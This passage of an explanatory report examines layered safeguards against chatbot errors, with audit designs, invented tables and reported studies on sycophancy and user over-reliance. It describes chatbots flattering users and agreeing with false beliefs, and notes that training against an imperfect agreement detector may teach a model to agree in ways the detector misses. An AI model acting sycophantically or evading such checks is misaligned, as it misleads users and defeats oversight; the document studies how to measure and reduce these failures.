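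A company can't tell from ordinary records whether its safeguards miss the same errors. The pharmacist never sees the answers that the checking model rejects, so nobody knows which of those the pharmacist would have missed. To test this, the checking model, the pharmacist and a sample of customers would all judge the same answers without seeing one another's verdicts. The wrong answers should be mistakes the chatbot actually made, since people may find planted errors easier or harder to spot. Training needs no separate test because every wrong answer is already a failure of training.

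The tester then counts how many wrong answers each layer missed and how many every layer missed, and compares the joint count with the product of the separate miss rates. Here are invented results for the checking model and the pharmacist:

| Wrong answers | Number | Missed by the checking model | Missed by the pharmacist | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
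| Easy to catch | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Hard to catch | 200 | 30 | 30 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Total | 400 | 40 | 40 | 5.0 | 16 |

An analyst who ignored difficulty would multiply 10 percent by 10 percent and expect 4 joint misses. Calculating the expected number separately for easy and hard answers raises the total to 5. The remaining 11 joint misses need another explanation, such as a style that leads both layers to miss errors.

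Difficulty can explain much more than this. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, 38.8 percent of the fake images got past all four models, about four times the 9.9 percent the researchers calculated for independent errors. But some image generators produced far more convincing fakes than others. Even if the models' errors were independent within each generator's images, the published detection rates imply that about 29 percent of the fakes would still get past all four. Roughly two thirds of the excess therefore comes from some generators' fakes being hard for every model.

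Kohli found the opposite. Grouping items by how much people disagreed about them explained only 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 14 percent with finer groups. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty 10,000 times, which keeps each judge's error rate but breaks any other link between judges. The correlation averaged 0.06 after shuffling and never reached the observed 0.39. This is a good test for dependence beyond measured difficulty, but the items people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models, so a better measure of difficulty might explain more.

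The tester should also report an interval for the result. In the pharmacy example, both layers missed the same 16 of 400 wrong answers, or 4 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval from 2.5 to 6.4 percent. If the layers' separate miss rates are exact, the two layers are equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers. If none of the 400 wrong answers had got past both layers, the tester could give only a lower limit for this effective number.

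With three or more layers, testing them in pairs is not enough. Suppose three layers each miss 10 of 100 wrong answers, and any two of them share 2 misses. All three might miss the same 2 answers, or each pair might share a different 2, in which case no wrong answer gets past all three. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model that used the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the exact interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, but even its lower end is above the prediction.

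After testing the layers separately, the company should run them in their normal order, with the pharmacist seeing the chatbot's answer and the checking model's verdict. If more errors get through than in the separate test, the layers are influencing one another. The tester should include correct answers in both tests and count how many the layers reject. If four independent layers each reject 5 percent of correct answers, together they will block almost 19 percent, and staff may start to ignore the warnings.

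### A paired-error audit for hospitals

Amoei and colleagues propose a test of this kind for hospitals that are considering using a language model as a second opinion. A clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then gives the same information to a fixed version of the model and scores both answers against a standard chosen in advance. Each case has one of four outcomes: both are right, only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong.

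These four counts show whether the model and clinicians make errors on the same cases, which overall accuracy does not show. Two models can both be right 90 percent of the time, but one may fail on the same cases as clinicians while the other is right on the cases they get wrong. Before the audit, the hospital would set limits on shared errors, including a stricter one for those that could cause serious harm. If the interval for shared errors includes the limit, the hospital would have to examine more cases or restrict the model's use.

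The audit requires a lot of expert work because serious harms are rare. If about 1 percent of cases involve a serious harm, the hospital needs around 1,000 cases to expect ten of them, and experts must establish the right answer in each case. Ten harms are enough to detect a problem but not to measure it precisely.

In a second stage of the audit, clinicians would use the model, because the first stage shows only how many errors the model *could* catch. In routine use, clinicians would still record their own judgement first, and an independent second clinician would review any case where they disagreed with the model. The hospital would repeat the counts on samples of real cases. It would also conduct a new audit after any major change to the model, because an update could improve the model's average accuracy while moving its remaining errors to the cases that clinicians also get wrong.

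Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published these four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed model on its own cases.

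## Reducing the shared cause

A developer can remove a harmful trait, weaken its effect on errors, weaken its effect on users' acceptance of those errors, or add a check that the trait can't influence. The invented chatbot that is ingratiating in half of its conversations illustrates how much each remedy might achieve. Its plain answers are wrong 5 percent of the time, and users accept 50 percent of those errors. Its ingratiating answers are wrong 15 percent of the time, and users accept 70 percent of those errors.

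| Remedy | Joint rate, half of conversations ingratiating | Joint rate, all ingratiating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| Halve the style's effect on errors (15% wrong becomes 10%) | 4.75% | 7.0% |
| Halve its effect on acceptance (70% accepted becomes 60%) | 5.75% | 9.0% |
| Remove the style | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Add a check that misses 20% of errors in either style | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The last row assumes that users stay as careful as before, which they may not if they know about the check.

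Halving either effect halves the covariance, from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points. But halving the effect on errors prevents more than twice as many joint failures as halving the effect on acceptance, because the style triples errors and raises acceptance by only two fifths. The difference is smaller for warmth. In the earlier example of a chatbot that is always warm, 14.9 percent of answers were both wrong and accepted. Halving the effect on errors would lower that to 12.5 percent, and halving the effect on acceptance to 13.1 percent.

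### Penalising agreement in training

To stop training from amplifying sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

As before, A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / β)

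In the example about muscle turning into fat, the average weight was 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1.0 for other answers, and β was 1, so the penalty is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. This cancels the agreeing answers' advantage, so agreement stays at 20 percent instead of rising to 27 percent. If the rewards already favour corrections, the penalty is zero.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree with users no more than before. It lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training can still favour clear answers over muddled ones. The correction doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had before this stage of training.

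A separate penalty for each request would take too much computing and might not carry over to new requests. An alternative is a single penalty that holds average agreement steady, but agreement could then still rise on the requests where raters are most biased, as long as it fell on others.

The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. The detector could be a language model or a probe of the chatbot's internal activity. But this agreement can be hard to detect, because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support the belief by what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the chatbot to agree in ways the detector misses. Users would probably miss much of this agreement too, so the chatbot's errors might become fewer but more convincing.

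Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among several answers. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal correction keeps more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty.

### Resisting pressure without becoming stubborn

A model can also stop agreeing with false beliefs by no longer revising its answers. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small models in two situations. In one, the model had answered correctly and the user suggested a wrong answer without evidence. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and then received a note with evidence for the right answer.

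They then trained the models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, a Llama model became 33 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer. But it also became 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it saw the note, and 49 points less likely when the user presented the same evidence as a personal view.

Training the same model both to resist pressure and to accept good corrections worked better on those questions. It yielded to pressure 26 points less often and corrected itself at least as often as before. However, across the 16 pairings of four models with four question sets, this training failed to improve both abilities in 7. Developers therefore need to test whether a less sycophantic model still accepts good corrections. The errors it makes by rejecting them may do less harm than sycophantic errors, since a user who already has evidence against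 an answer is unlikely to accept it.

### A short instruction

Changing a chatbot's instructions is much cheaper than retraining it. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. A judge model rated each reply from 1 (none) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). Requests for praise drew the most sycophantic replies, with an average score of 3.27. When one user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", the reply assured them it was a breakthrough.

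A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement and challenge false premises lowered the average sycophancy score for these requests by 61 percent, to 1.28. Because the scale starts at 1, this was nearly nine tenths of the largest possible fall. Across all seven types of prompt, the average fell from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer instruction, which made the model check facts and decide on its stance before replying, lowered it only to 1.42. The short instruction worked better in seven of the eight models.

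The audit is stronger evidence about flattery than about errors. The judge gave 94 percent of replies the top score for truthfulness, which left little room for improvement. All the prompts invited sycophancy, so the audit can't show whether the instruction also made the models reject true statements.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the judge was one of the Gemini models under test. A judge from another company agreed with 93 percent of its pass-or-fail verdicts, but the Gemini judge's severity scores correlated at only 0.23 with those of a human panel of Keough and four others, three of them relatives.

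### Keeping the warmth and losing the errors

If developers can make a model warm without making it less accurate, the link between warmth and errors is not inherent. Shi and colleagues partly succeeded. Besides the warm training that did little harm to factual accuracy, they tested an instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones. With it, GPT-4o-mini scored within about one point of its plain-instruction result on school mathematics and did better on trivia than with any other instruction they tried. The warmest instruction, by contrast, cut the mathematics score from 91.5 to 84.6 percent.

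Adding expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to questions lowered the original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning from 43 to 29 percent, and the model sometimes pointed users to crisis support when it should have answered. The accuracy of the version trained to be warm on examples that resembled the tests fell only from 53 to 49 percent. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models, so this result suggests that the effect depends on how developers make a model warm.

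Sycophancy was harder to remove. Even with the best instruction, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89 percent of the time on a sycophancy test. Training that matched the tone to the subject reduced the Llama model's rate only from 96 to 90 percent. These results come from small or older models, but they suggest that warmth need not damage factual knowledge, and that a developer who fixes the tone still has to deal with sycophancy separately.

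A model can be polite without giving way. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined replies to users who challenged a model's claim. The model kept to its claim in 59 percent of replies with an apology and 68 percent of those without one. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a model can also apologise while repeating a mistake.

### Helping users reject errors

Measures that make users more careful can also make them reject right answers. Of every 1,000 ingratiating answers in the running example, 150 are wrong and 850 are right. Halving the style's effect on acceptance prevents 15 joint failures. If the measure also made users 10 percentage points less likely to accept right answers, they would reject 85 more right answers. It would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 5.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

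General suspicion seems to make people reject right answers too. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were almost as wary of right answers as of wrong ones. Each one-standard-deviation increase in their difficulty rating went with 79 percent lower odds of accepting a right answer. Knowledge about chatbots looks more useful. A one-standard-deviation increase in that knowledge went with about 50 percent higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and no detectable loss of accuracy when it was right.

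People may be able to learn this kind of judgement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who took an AI literacy lesson were about 16 percentage points less likely than others to accept suggested prompts, and they judged the AI's answers more accurately.

Warnings are less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an intervention that reduced people's general trust in AI but not the influence of its false statements. The banner on the sycophantic chatbot had a similar effect.

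*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases the participant had checked sources.

But sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, then see an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but what they did depended heavily on the sources:

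| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to the AI's right answer after a mistake | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Few cases involved wrong advice, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the sources. A physician who already found an answer plausible may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. The AI was also right on 93 percent of questions when its sources seemed to support it, compared with 66 percent when they did not. Apparent support is therefore a useful signal on average, but it is dangerous when the AI got its error from a misleading document and then shows that document to the physician.

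*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research finding that expressions of uncertainty also reduce reliance, particularly when the model uses the first person, as in "I'm not sure". They should lead users to reject few right answers if the model sounds unsure mainly when it is likely to be wrong. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged too rarely to protect users much.

Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces overreliance more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing people to think first has sometimes increased overreliance. The physicians in the skin study all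 answered first but still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the AI was wrong.

Making answers easier to check may work better than asking users for more effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

### Checks that the wording can't reach

Engineers use several defences against common-cause failure. Separation keeps one event from reaching every backup, for example by running cables through different rooms. Using different methods, such as driving one pump with electricity and another with steam, prevents a single fault from stopping both. Staggered testing, in which backups are tested at different times, helps engineers find a shared fault sooner and makes one bad maintenance session less likely to disable every backup.

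A company can apply separation to AI answers by hiding the chatbot's wording from the reviewer. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot cheerfully tells a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that ibuprofen is fine for back pain. The pharmacist would see only the customer's age, their other medicines and the question of whether they can safely take ibuprofen, without the chatbot's friendly tone, its explanation or the customer's own opinion. After the pharmacist records an answer, software would compare it with the chatbot's. If reviewing every question from scratch takes too long, the pharmacist could see the bare claim that the two medicines are safe together, although this still reveals the chatbot's conclusion.

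In the running example, suppose a reviewer who reads the full answers misses 20 percent of the plain errors and 50 percent of the ingratiating ones. The joint rate then falls from 6.5 to 2.9 percent. If hiding the wording lowers the miss rate for ingratiating errors to 20 percent as well, the joint rate falls to 1.3 percent.

Hiding an answer's wording from the reviewer doesn't help with hard questions or with misconceptions the reviewer shares. Someone also has to extract the claim accurately, and a model doing this might drop an important qualification. Reviewing claims one at a time would miss an answer that misleads by selecting which true statements to include.

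A check that uses a different method should draw on different evidence too. A database of drug interactions isn't affected by tone and may not contain the web pages that led to the chatbot's error. An ordinary web search may be less independent than it seems. Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so participants who searched could find the same mistake. Those who visited more ordinary websites were not detectably more accurate.

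A company can stagger updates as well as tests. If it moves its chatbot and its checking model to the same new base model on the same night, both may acquire the same blind spot. If it updates them a month apart, the old checker may catch the new chatbot's errors. The company could also test each safeguard with known wrong answers every four weeks, keeping the two tests two weeks apart. A fault that both tests can reveal would then last at most two weeks before a test, compared with four if the company ran both tests on the same day.

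### The price in approval

These remedies can make a chatbot less popular. People rated the objective persona less trustworthy and less satisfying than the ordinary version, and *Is That Clear?* notes that people also give lower ratings to measures that make them deliberate. A developer that competes for users therefore has a reason to keep a trait that causes errors, especially if users rarely discover them.

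The incentive is weaker for extreme sycophancy. The hard-sycophantic persona was no more popular than the ordinary one. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, reports that users complained about GPT-4o's flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people saw more sycophantic replies as more empathetic and agreeable, but not more trustworthy. Developers may therefore be able to reduce flattery without losing users' trust, though the chatbot may seem less empathetic.

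After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Such tests give staff a reason to reject a version that users like. The company later made GPT-5 warmer, with phrases such as "Good question", and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that OpenAI did not explain how praising users' questions differs from sycophancy.

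Developers can reply that warmth is valuable in itself, particularly to people in distress. Shi and colleagues provide some support for this. Training on warm conversations raised the average score on a set of mental-health questions by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.9 for DeepSeek, and left Qwen's almost unchanged. Training on the same conversations in their original tone lowered all three scores. But another AI model scored the replies, so the results show that the replies read as better support, not that anyone felt or coped better.

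Warmth might also help people accept corrections. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot made false statements, and then the chatbot itself, an expert or a web page corrected them. All three reduced belief in the falsehood by similar amounts, but the chatbot kept more of its credibility when it corrected itself. Participants who had told the chatbot more about themselves changed their minds more, but only when the chatbot corrected itself. They chose how much to disclose, so this doesn't prove that a closer relationship caused the change. Still, it suggests that a friendly tone could help deliver corrections that an independent check has found.
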